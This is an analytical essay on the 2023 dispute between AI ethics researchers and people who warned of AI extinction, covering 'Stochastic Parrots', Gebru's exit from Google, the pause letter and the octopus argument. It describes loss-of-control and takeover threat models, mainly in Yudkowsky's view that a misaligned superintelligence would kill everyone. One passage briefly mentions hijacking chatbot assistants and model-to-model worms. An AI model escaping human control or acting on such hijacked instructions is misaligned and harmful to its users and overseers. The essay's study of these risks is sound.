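# The 2023 Public Dispute Between AI Ethics Researchers and Those Who Warned of Human Extinction

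## The two groups of researchers before March 2023

In 2023 two groups of people who study the dangers of artificial intelligence argued in public about which dangers deserve attention. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, exploited labour and decisions for which nobody is held accountable. AI safety researchers try to prevent accidents with highly capable systems, misuse of them, and a loss of control in which people could no longer correct or stop them. Between March and May, two open letters and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google made human extinction by AI front-page news. Many AI ethics researchers rejected the warnings as distraction and hype, and people who took the warnings seriously accused them of dismissing the risk of catastrophe.

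The labels are rough. Some scholars who study the harm AI already does to identifiable people dislike having their work called "ethics" or being paired with "AI safety" at all.

Both fields took shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026). AI ethics research gathered around a workshop on fairness in machine learning, first held in 2014. Its co-founder Moritz Hardt told Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, that "people thought it was silly to work on this", because they assumed that humans were biased and algorithms were not. In 2016 the workshop filled a hall at New York University, with Google and Microsoft as its only corporate sponsors. "AI safety" used to mean practical matters such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. The newer sense goes back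 to writings by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) on machines that could end humanity. The technical work that followed concentrated on "alignment", getting AI systems to do what people intend. Critics faulted AI safety research for its ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

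### The people

Timnit Gebru designed audio circuits at Apple before she took a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. She and Joy Buolamwini, then a student at MIT, produced the Gender Shades study of 2018, one of the best-known results in AI ethics. They tested commercial services that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men. The results embarrassed companies including Microsoft, where Gebru worked at the time.

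Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images, turned to the field's problems after one of her systems captioned a burning oil depot "great view". She started Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017 and brought Gebru in as co-leader the next year. Deborah Raji came to the subject from a start-up, where she found that a nudity and violence filter she had helped build flagged people of colour more often. Emily Bender is a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. Meredith Whittaker left Google in 2019 after clashing with management over AI ethics and a Pentagon drone contract, and went on to lead the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, criticises AI products that do not work as their sellers claim.

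Among those who warned of extinction, Yudkowsky had argued the longest and in the starkest terms. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects a machine much smarter than people to kill them unless someone solves alignment first. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the first of the two open letters. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the second.

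Hinton and Yoshua Bengio fit this group less well than the events of 2023 suggest, because neither had focused on extinction before that year. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. They joined late, which is a large part of why the warnings spread so widely.

AI safety researchers also disagreed with one another. In *Reform AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared their field to a religion with two branches. He wrote that members of the "Orthodox" branch around Yudkowsky tended to think a few elite engineers would decide humanity's fate within a decade or two, and that the "Reform" branch included a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies.

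### What a large language model does

The dispute centred on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text. Bouscarrat (2021), in *Breaking news in NLP*, illustrates the task with a gap in a sentence: "Do not miss our … tomorrow!" The model gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap, such as 3% for "session", 2.5% for "sale" and 1% for "webinar". Some models use the words on both sides of the gap, but those behind chatbots use only the words before it.

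Training repeats this exercise an enormous number of times on real text. After each guess, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word a human wrote would score a little higher. To produce text, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the end and predicts again.

Such a system reproduces patterns in the text it learns from, even though nobody types opinions into it. Rolling Stone India describes a test in which researchers had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, finish sentences. It completed "The man worked as" with "a car salesman at the local Wal-Mart" and "the woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya".

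Increasing the size of these programs changed what they could do. In 2019, Google's BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 570 gigabytes.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Bender whether she had written anything on the ethics of these models. She had not, so they wrote it together, with one of Bender's students, Mitchell and three others from Google. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, reported no new experiments. They surveyed existing work and asked whether language models could be too big. The title describes a system that strings word forms together by probability, without reference to meaning. These are the risks they named:

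- Training uses a great deal of energy and money. They cited an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one model, against about five tonnes a year for the average person. That model went through an unusually costly automated search for the best design; training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The benefits go mostly to people who are already well off, and climate change reaches the poorest first.
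- Text from the web over-represents some people. GPT-2 learned from pages linked on Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were under 30. Crude filters can make this worse, since a list of banned sexual words also removes pages that gay and transgender people wrote for one another.
- A model trained on old text fixes old attitudes in place while social movements change how people speak.
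- Companies gather more text than anyone can document, so nobody can check what is in it or hold anyone to account for it.
- Researchers spend their effort on beating tests of language understanding with systems that, in the authors' view, have none, and neglect other approaches.
- Readers take fluent output for the words of someone who stands behind them. Stereotypes and abuse then spread, and the next model trains on them. Extremists could fill recruitment forums cheaply. Smooth mistranslations deceive too: Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.
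- Biases can enter systems that sort people or rank search results, where those affected never see them.
- A determined user can extract personal information from the training data, and larger models leak more of it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not list machines escaping human control among its risks. The closest it comes is a warning in its conclusion that applications built to imitate humans believably carry a "risk of extreme harms", meaning harm to society and to particular social groups.

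### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Mitchell expected the paper to seem boring. But in November 2020, a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru and the company agree that her departure followed this demand, but they disagree about nearly everything else.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the team shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. He said reviewers then found that it "ignored too much relevant research", including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru replied that she would leave and work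 on an end date unless Google met her conditions, which included naming everyone consulted in the review. Dean wrote that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

Gebru wrote to colleagues that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and had told the press and policy staff about the project before writing it and then waited two months for their comments. Her manager was allowed to read her the objections but not to give her a copy. According to Simonite, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future work. Otherwise she would leave after she had had time to steady her team. She also sent an angry email to a list for women in her division, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". On 2 December Kacholia ended her employment with immediate effect, and Gebru said that Google had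 fired her.

It seems fair to say that Gebru was "pushed out". She had raised the possibility of leaving, but she proposed a later date. Kacholia's reply also cited her email to colleagues as "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which is a reason to dismiss someone and has little to do with accepting a resignation.

Dean's complaint about the scholarship is harder to accept as the whole reason. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) counted 128 references in the draft and found that it did mention work on smaller, cheaper models. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. Authors normally add missing citations when they revise, and the conference accepted the paper. None of this shows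 who wanted the paper stopped, or why. Some employees blamed the company's commercial interest in language models, while others suspected a turf war with rival teams. Gebru also had a long record of confronting managers about racism and sexism.

Mitchell's firing was less directly connected to the paper. She criticised Gebru's removal in public and, according to Simonite's sources, ran a script through her work email to collect notes on incidents she thought discriminatory. Google locked her out in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows* quotes the company's reason, the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The paper appeared that March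 with four names, the last of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether".

Dean later apologised for how Google had handled Gebru's exit, but the company never released the findings of its review. The conference dropped Google as a sponsor. Raji concluded that "the true accountability needs to come from the outside". AI ethics researchers still had this episode in mind two years later, when technology executives began to warn about their own products.

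### From a specialist quarrel to a public one

The disagreement about priorities began before the letters and before the trouble at Google. In 2016, after a conference where she had counted six other Black people among 8,500 attendees, Gebru wrote on Facebook, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world". She worried instead about the "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance" of the people building them.

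By the summer of 2022, the split was clear enough for a general news site to explain. In *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, published in Vox on 10 August, Piper (2022) described the two groups as "deeply divided". In her account, one group worried about privacy and biased systems, for example that a woman would be refused the credit limit given to a man with identical qualifications. The other feared that people would hand the future to systems whose goals they do not understand and cannot influence. Piper also observed that the two groups often worked on similar problems, so subject matter alone does not easily explain the hostility.

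Aaronson noticed the hostility too. He said in a talk in November 2022 that the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström recounts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Only months earlier, Aaronson had thought that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. We cannot tell from a journalist's article and a newcomer's remark how many researchers felt this way. Still, if a leading computer scientist could miss the quarrel until 2022, it was not widely known outside the two fields.

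That changed on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a language model that anyone could question through a web page. Until then, most people had met such models only inside other products, such as Google's search engine, without noticing them. Now students used ChatGPT to write term papers, and another company's chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. Both groups of researchers could cite ChatGPT as evidence. Users could run into the made-up facts and stereotypes that AI ethics researchers had described, but they could also be startled by how capable it was, which gave AI safety researchers an audience. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023, and the first open letter appeared later that month.

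## March 2023: the pause letter and its critics

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, but it became public on about 28 March. The institute called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every major laboratory. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the institute said, governments should impose a moratorium.

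The institute argued that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. It quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might become important "at some point" before developers train future systems, and answered, "That point is now." During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules. Independent auditors would then check that systems built under those rules were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

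Critics focused on four questions in the letter's second paragraph. The institute asked whether people should let machines fill their news and conversations with "propaganda and untruth", and whether they should hand every job to machines, even the jobs they enjoy. It also asked whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds" that might one day outsmart and replace humans, and whether losing control of civilisation was a risk worth taking. The letter does not use the word "extinction", though the question about nonhuman minds comes close to describing it.

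The institute also listed policies that would take far longer than six months to put in place. It wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of the most capable models and the largest stocks of computing power, and auditing and certification. It proposed watermarks and records of origin so that people could tell real images and text from synthetic ones and trace leaked models. Developers would be liable for harm. Governments would pay for technical safety research and for institutions to handle the economic and political disruption.

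### Signatures, real and false

More than 1,100 people had signed by the Tuesday night, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, and the Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Several researchers at Google's DeepMind laboratory also signed, but nobody from OpenAI did. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign.

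Some of the early signatures were fake. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists impostors who signed as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, confirmed to Pirate Wires that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake and that the institute had removed them. The institute said someone had shared the letter on social media before the agreed date, when it could not yet check new signatures. It then stopped displaying signatures until it had verified them.

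The institute's funding drew suspicion too. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, according to Vice. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the Musk Foundation gave another €3,531,696 in 2021, more than any other donor the institute listed that year. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, so some people thought he wanted to hold back a competitor. Tegmark called this "quite hilarious" and said that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Whether money and rivalry motivated the warnings became a separate dispute later that year.

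### How the letter cited "Stochastic Parrots"

The letter begins, "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". The institute cited twelve works in support, including books by Bostrom, Russell and Tegmark. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" is first in the list, which is alphabetical.

Bender objected on Twitter within days. In posts quoted by Vice, she wrote that she and her co-authors had warned against the rush to ever larger models, but that the risks "have never been about 'too powerful AI'". She said they were about power concentrated in the hands of people, models reproducing systems of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and the information people rely on. She called the letter "dripping" with hype. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, she conceded that the laboratories might be in an out-of-control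 race but disputed the letter's account of what they had developed.

Tegmark defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said that citing people "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter. Even by that standard, the citation is a mistake. The paper supports the claim that language models can seriously harm society, but its authors deny that such models understand anything, and their argument does not depend on "human-competitive intelligence". The institute could have cited them accurately by leaving those words out.

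Reuters counted four experts who objected to the use of their work. Three of them, Bender, Gebru and Mitchell, had co-written the same paper. The fourth was Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, who had argued that present-day AI could already affect how people make decisions about climate change and nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Hendrycks, whose work the institute also cited, stood by the letter and said it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

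Mitchell, who by then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. That would work in principle, but the letter doesn't specify a number. Mitchell thought the letter treated "questionable ideas as a given" and advanced priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

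### The reply of 31 March

On 31 March the paper's four named authors responded in a joint statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), which Gebru founded after her time at Google. They agreed with a number of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, and had proposed some of them in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations and drew attention to imagined machines.

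They then wrote that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" and named three:

- Companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a few.
- Synthetic media are multiplying, which reproduces oppression and makes information less reliable.
- Power is gathering in the hands of a few people, which makes social inequality worse.

The letter's text supports only part of this criticism. The institute wrote nothing about the pay of people who label data or filter abuse, or about whose work the models learn from. Its question about jobs concerns work that machines might take over. But the criticism is wrong about synthetic media. The question about propaganda addresses that problem, and watermarking, which the four authors had just endorsed, is a remedy for it. National Review reported that Bender had said she was glad the signatories were asking that question,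 before calling the later questions "unhinged".

Whether the letter addressed concentrated power is harder to judge. The institute wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and it proposed regulators, audits and liability to restrain them. It did not mention inequality, or discrimination, which is the oldest concern of AI ethics research. The letter's goals for today's systems are that they become "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", but not "fair". The critics seem right that the institute neglected the people AI already hurts, but "none" is an overstatement.

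DAIR also criticised longtermism, calling it a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harm. It associated the Future of Life Institute with a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. The philosopher Émile Torres, quoted in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, accused longtermists of creating the danger they now feared. Torres said they had presented artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do almost anything people can, as humanity's saviour, and that billionaires had believed them and companies had set out to build it.

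This may well explain why the institute cares about the subject, but the letter does not argue from the interests of people in the distant future. A reader who cares only about people alive today would still have reason to worry about losing control of AI within their lifetime. The longtermism charge does not refute the letter, because it shows neither that this is unlikely nor that a pause would not help.

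The authors' objection to the phrase "digital minds" was more original. They argued that people who describe a program as a mind trust its output too readily and also blame the wrong party. If a chatbot gives bad advice, for example, it seems to have made a bad decision, when in fact a company chose its training data, designed it and released it. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

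The institute's language does invite this confusion, as when it refers to disruptions "that AI will cause", but its proposals do not, since it asked companies to stop and wanted the law to hold someone liable. One can also accept everything the four authors wrote about responsibility and still fear that builders will lose control of what they build, because a company can be fully to blame for an accident it cannot stop.

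The authors' own demands were about rules for companies:

- People should always be able to tell when they are looking at synthetic media.
- Companies should document and disclose their training data and the architecture of their models.
- Builders should answer for what their products put out, and should have to make them safe to use.

Both the letter and the reply call for labelling synthetic media and holding builders liable. The reply also calls for disclosing training data, but it does not call for the pause proposed in the letter.

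These critics agreed that technology executives should not make decisions about AI alone, but they did not want to leave the matter to academics either, since most of those, they said, depended on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted a say for the people AI affects most, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", women forced to wear specific clothing, workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers who struggled to pay their bills. They also rejected the idea that society must "adapt" to AI, because they saw the race to build larger models as a series of decisions made for profit, which regulation could change.

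### Narayanan and Kapoor on speculative and actual risks

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor shared more of the institute's agenda. In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed that misinformation, labour and safety are three of the main risks of AI. But they complained that in each case the letter warns of a speculative danger and ignores a related one that already exists.

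The speculative danger with misinformation is that malicious people will use language models to flood the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted this because spreading lies is harder than writing them. They had seen no prominent campaign that used language models, even though models good enough for the purpose had been freely available for a while. They thought the actual danger was careless use, since language models produce plausible statements whether or not they are true, and people tend to trust automated systems too much. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

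The speculative danger to labour is that AI will make all jobs obsolete. The institute's evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans included OpenAI's own report that GPT-4 had done well in law and medical exams. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a test designed for people shows little about how useful a program is at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a product's power and so flatters the company that sells it. They saw power shifting from workers to companies instead. Firms built image generators from artists' work without payment or credit, and workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT were paid less than two dollars an hour. A pause on new models would not help these artists or workers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts.

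On safety, they contrasted the risk of losing control of civilisation with ordinary computer security risks. Users had already got nearly every released chatbot to reveal confidential details. An attacker might hijack a personal assistant built on a language model to expose someone's data or shut down systems, or might write a worm that spreads from one model to the next. Existing models were already vulnerable to these attacks.

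The essay supports its claims about actual harms better than its case against the speculative ones. ChatGPT was four months old, so the absence of a famous propaganda campaign proved little. The institute had asked about "untruth" as well as propaganda, which would cover CNET's mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor did not argue that catastrophe is impossible. Vice reports that Narayanan called the letter's worries "valid long-term concerns" on Twitter, but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harm. The essay does not show how much attention or money was lost this way, a question that came to dominate the dispute that summer.

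Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the pause itself. The institute's examples of technologies that society had halted included human cloning, and they thought the letter treated AI like nuclear weapons, which a few governments can control by guarding rare materials. Language models are far cheaper, and many people know how to build them. A four-gigabyte compressed model with about GPT-3's ability already ran on a 2020 laptop. They added that progress now came less from larger models than from connecting models to other software. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool.

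The laptop example does not address the institute's request, which was to pause only training runs beyond GPT-4. Very few companies could afford such runs, and the institute had no plan to recall the small models already in circulation. But the objection will grow stronger if costs keep falling, because more people will be able to do what only the largest companies could do in 2023.

### How the institute and the signatories answered

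The Future of Life Institute published its answers on the same day as the DAIR statement. It replied "Absolutely not" to the question of whether it was unconcerned about present harms. It named discrimination, misinformation, economic concentration, damage to workers, weapons and environmental damage, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. It wrote that these were "not mutually exclusive challenges". This list is fuller than anything in the letter, and the institute would have been harder to attack if the letter had included it.

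On hype, the institute said it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected. It conceded that "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but said that if they were right, the consequences would be profound. Andrew Sepielli, commenting at Daily Nous, worried instead that careful developers might obey the letter while careless ones ignored it and got ahead. The institute thought six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

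Many signatories had more in common with the critics than the public dispute suggested. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. The two MIT students wrote the paper for a course, and it was not peer reviewed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not envision the letter's apocalyptic scenario. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed because it was the first time many technology leaders had said in public that AI was too important to leave to the market.

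These people often had concerns close to those of AI ethics researchers. They spoke of misinformation, fraud, users growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs and concentrated power. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought companies were releasing products they did not understand, which he called "just bad engineering". The sample is small, and people who answer students' emails may differ from those who do not. Still, it is enough to show that signing the pause letter was poor evidence that someone expected machines to take over.

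### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter too mild. In a TIME article published on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium was better than none but that the institute was "understating the seriousness of the situation". He was concerned with AI much smarter than humans rather than AI that merely competes with them. He expected that if anyone built a much smarter machine under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

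He argued that nobody knew how to make an AI system care about people, and that a powerful system that did not care about them would use the world's resources, including their bodies, for something else. He also argued that nobody could tell in advance which training run would produce a dangerous system. Engineers normally learn from failures, but he expected the first serious failure here to kill everyone. It had taken more than 60 years to reach the AI of 2023, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long.

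He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and set a limit on computing power and lower it over the years. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. After readers accused him of advocating nuclear strikes, he explained that he meant accepting the risk that another country might retaliate. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

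Yudkowsky supported these claims with reasoning and comparisons, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, but cited no measurements of any AI system. Readers who doubt that much smarter machines are near, or that the first one must be made safe on the first attempt, will find little in the article to change their minds. The charge of longtermism also fits the article poorly, because he appealed on behalf of people already alive, above all his partner's young daughter, who had just lost a tooth and who he feared would not live to grow up.

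### No laboratory paused

No major AI laboratory stopped training. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Sundar Pichai would not promise to pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). In September, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found the work "still charging ahead". Peter Reiner, a signatory whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, believed that companies had become somewhat more cautious but admitted that it was impossible to know.

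When Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, asked Tegmark about the failure, Tegmark said that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim had been to let people discuss a slowdown without being taken for "Luddite scaremongers". Although the letter explicitly demands an immediate pause, the students' interviews from that spring suggest that many signatories had seen it the same way from the start, which makes his explanation less likely to be an excuse after the fact.

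The letter did much better as publicity. Hearings in the US Senate and safety promises at the White House followed within months, although ChatGPT's popularity would probably have led to some of this anyway. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

The critics did not get what they wanted either. In March, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had called for openness about training data. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained that no major company had committed to this and that no new laws had passed.

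## Are large language models only stochastic parrots?

People who argued over the pause letter often disagreed about what a language model is. The warnings of 2023 look baseless if these programs only recombine pieces of human text, because it is hard to see how a superior intelligence could emerge from them. But if the programs do something more, the phrase "stochastic parrot" gave people a catchy reason to ignore a real danger.

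A chess program beats every human player without understanding anything in the ordinary sense, and an AI system could likewise do great damage without understanding. What AI agents do when they act on their own is better evidence of danger, but there was very little of it in early 2023, and people argued about understanding instead.

### Three claims in one definition

In the 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from the text it was trained on. The model goes by how likely the forms are to appear together, "without any reference to meaning". "Forms" here are words as marks or sounds, apart from what anyone uses them to say. The definition and the argument around it contain three claims:

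- A system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning.
- The text it produces is mostly a recombination of text from its training data.
- Readers supply the meaning that they think they find in the output.

People who believe that a language model only computes word statistics also tend to believe that its words mean nothing, and people who reject one claim tend to reject the other. But someone could consistently believe that a model computes far more than word statistics and still deny that its words mean anything.

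The claim about readers has the longest history. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, retells the story of ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by following simple rules. If a user typed "You hate me", ELIZA swapped the pronouns and added a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected anyone who saw the rules to realise that the program understood nothing. Instead, his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversation with it, and psychologists talked about using it to widen access to therapy.

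Bender argues that people make sense of language by imagining the mind of whoever produced it. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark: "Never ask two China trips to the same party." The listener has to work out that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China.

But listeners do the same with human speakers, and nobody concludes that the speakers meant nothing. This habit makes fluent conversation poor evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that understanding is absent.

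The 2021 paper based its claim about recombination partly on tests that BERT, Google's model, had passed for the wrong reasons. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) describe one of these tests in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. (This is Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, not Margaret Mitchell.) BERT was given an argument that felons should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. It then had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT did nearly as well as people on such questions. Researchers then noticed that words like "not" helped give away the answer. When they changed the questions to remove that clue, BERT did little better than guessing.

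That is strong evidence about BERT. It says much less about later models, which may or may not rely on the same tricks.

### The octopus

The claim that form cannot give meaning comes from Bender and Koller. *To Dissect an Octopus* traces their argument to a long Twitter dispute in 2018. The argument won a prize at the field's main conference two years later.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the "communicative intents" people use them to convey. To understand someone is to work out the intent from the expression. When a person says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A language model's training data contains expressions but no intents, so they conclude that the model cannot learn how the two connect, however much text it gets.

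They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

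How long the trick works depends on what A wants to talk about. Small talk is easy, because the replies only need to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope and could not pick one out from a set of objects. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A is satisfied. When an angry bear chases A, A grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon, but O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, which produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

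Bender and Koller add two narrower cases. Suppose someone trains a model on all the Java code on a public website, but never shows it what any program does when it runs, and then asks it to run one. Or suppose someone trains a model on English text and on photographs without ever connecting the two, and then asks how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair, and argue that this is because the training data lacks meaning.

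### Objections to the octopus argument

The obvious objection is that there is an enormous amount of text to learn from. Bender and Koller answer that people constantly think of new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that O can only memorise, but it would not need to store every reply if it could generalise.

Their prediction about the bear has also held up poorly, since the chatbots of 2023 could already give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender could point out that the chatbots had trained on countless pages about wild animals, while O had only two people's messages, but Bender and Koller had written that the amount of text was "not relevant to our point". If more text is enough to pass the test, the test does not detect what they thought O lacked.

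Another objection is that text contains more than form. Programmers publish their code with unit tests, which state what output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller concede that a system could learn something of the meaning of the programming language Java from these tests, though they think a human would have to equip it to recognise them. Ordinary English has rough equivalents, such as worked sums and directions from one street to another.

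The argument also applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. Bender and Koller exempt systems that get additional information, such as photographs linked to words or reading tests with the right answers marked. OpenAI had already gone beyond pure text prediction with ChatGPT, using people's ratings of its answers to adjust the model. Developers also trained later models on images and on the results of running code. So even if Bender and Koller are right about text prediction, their argument does not settle what the systems at the centre of the 2023 dispute could learn.

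Researchers also disagree about how to define meaning. Some think that a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. Mitchell and Krakauer quote a group who hold this view and think that language models probably capture "important aspects of meaning". Under Bender and Koller's definition, that role is at best a reflection of meaning.

Programs had begun to learn translation from separate collections of text in two languages, without any matched examples. Bender and Koller admitted that if these programs became as accurate as conventional ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding, which makes it hard to think of a result that would count against them.

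"Climbing towards NLU" (2020) points out that children do not pick up a language from television. Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes did not learn German from them. This is good evidence about children, but machines may learn differently, and they get far more words than any child hears.

### The case against the parrot in 2023

Hinton accepted that language models only predict the next word, but in interviews that year he argued that a system has to understand what came before to predict the next word really well. One of his examples was a riddle he gave to GPT-4, in which the rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, yellow paint fades to white within a year, and he wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 answered that he should repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones to fade.

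His argument explains why training might produce understanding, since understanding would improve the predictions, but it does not show that this happens. BERT succeeded by using the word "not", a much simpler method that worked just as well as understanding until researchers changed the test.

Bubeck and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft gave a longer list of examples in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which reported on an early, then unreleased version of GPT-4. They looked for tasks that were unlikely to have an answer on the web, such as how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three square and putting the laptop on top. This version produced only text, so they asked it to draw a unicorn by writing code for a diagram. The result was a recognisable animal, and when the researchers deleted the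 horn from the code, GPT-4 could put it back in the right place. They concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of AGI, though they admitted that their method was somewhat subjective and informal.

### Othello-GPT

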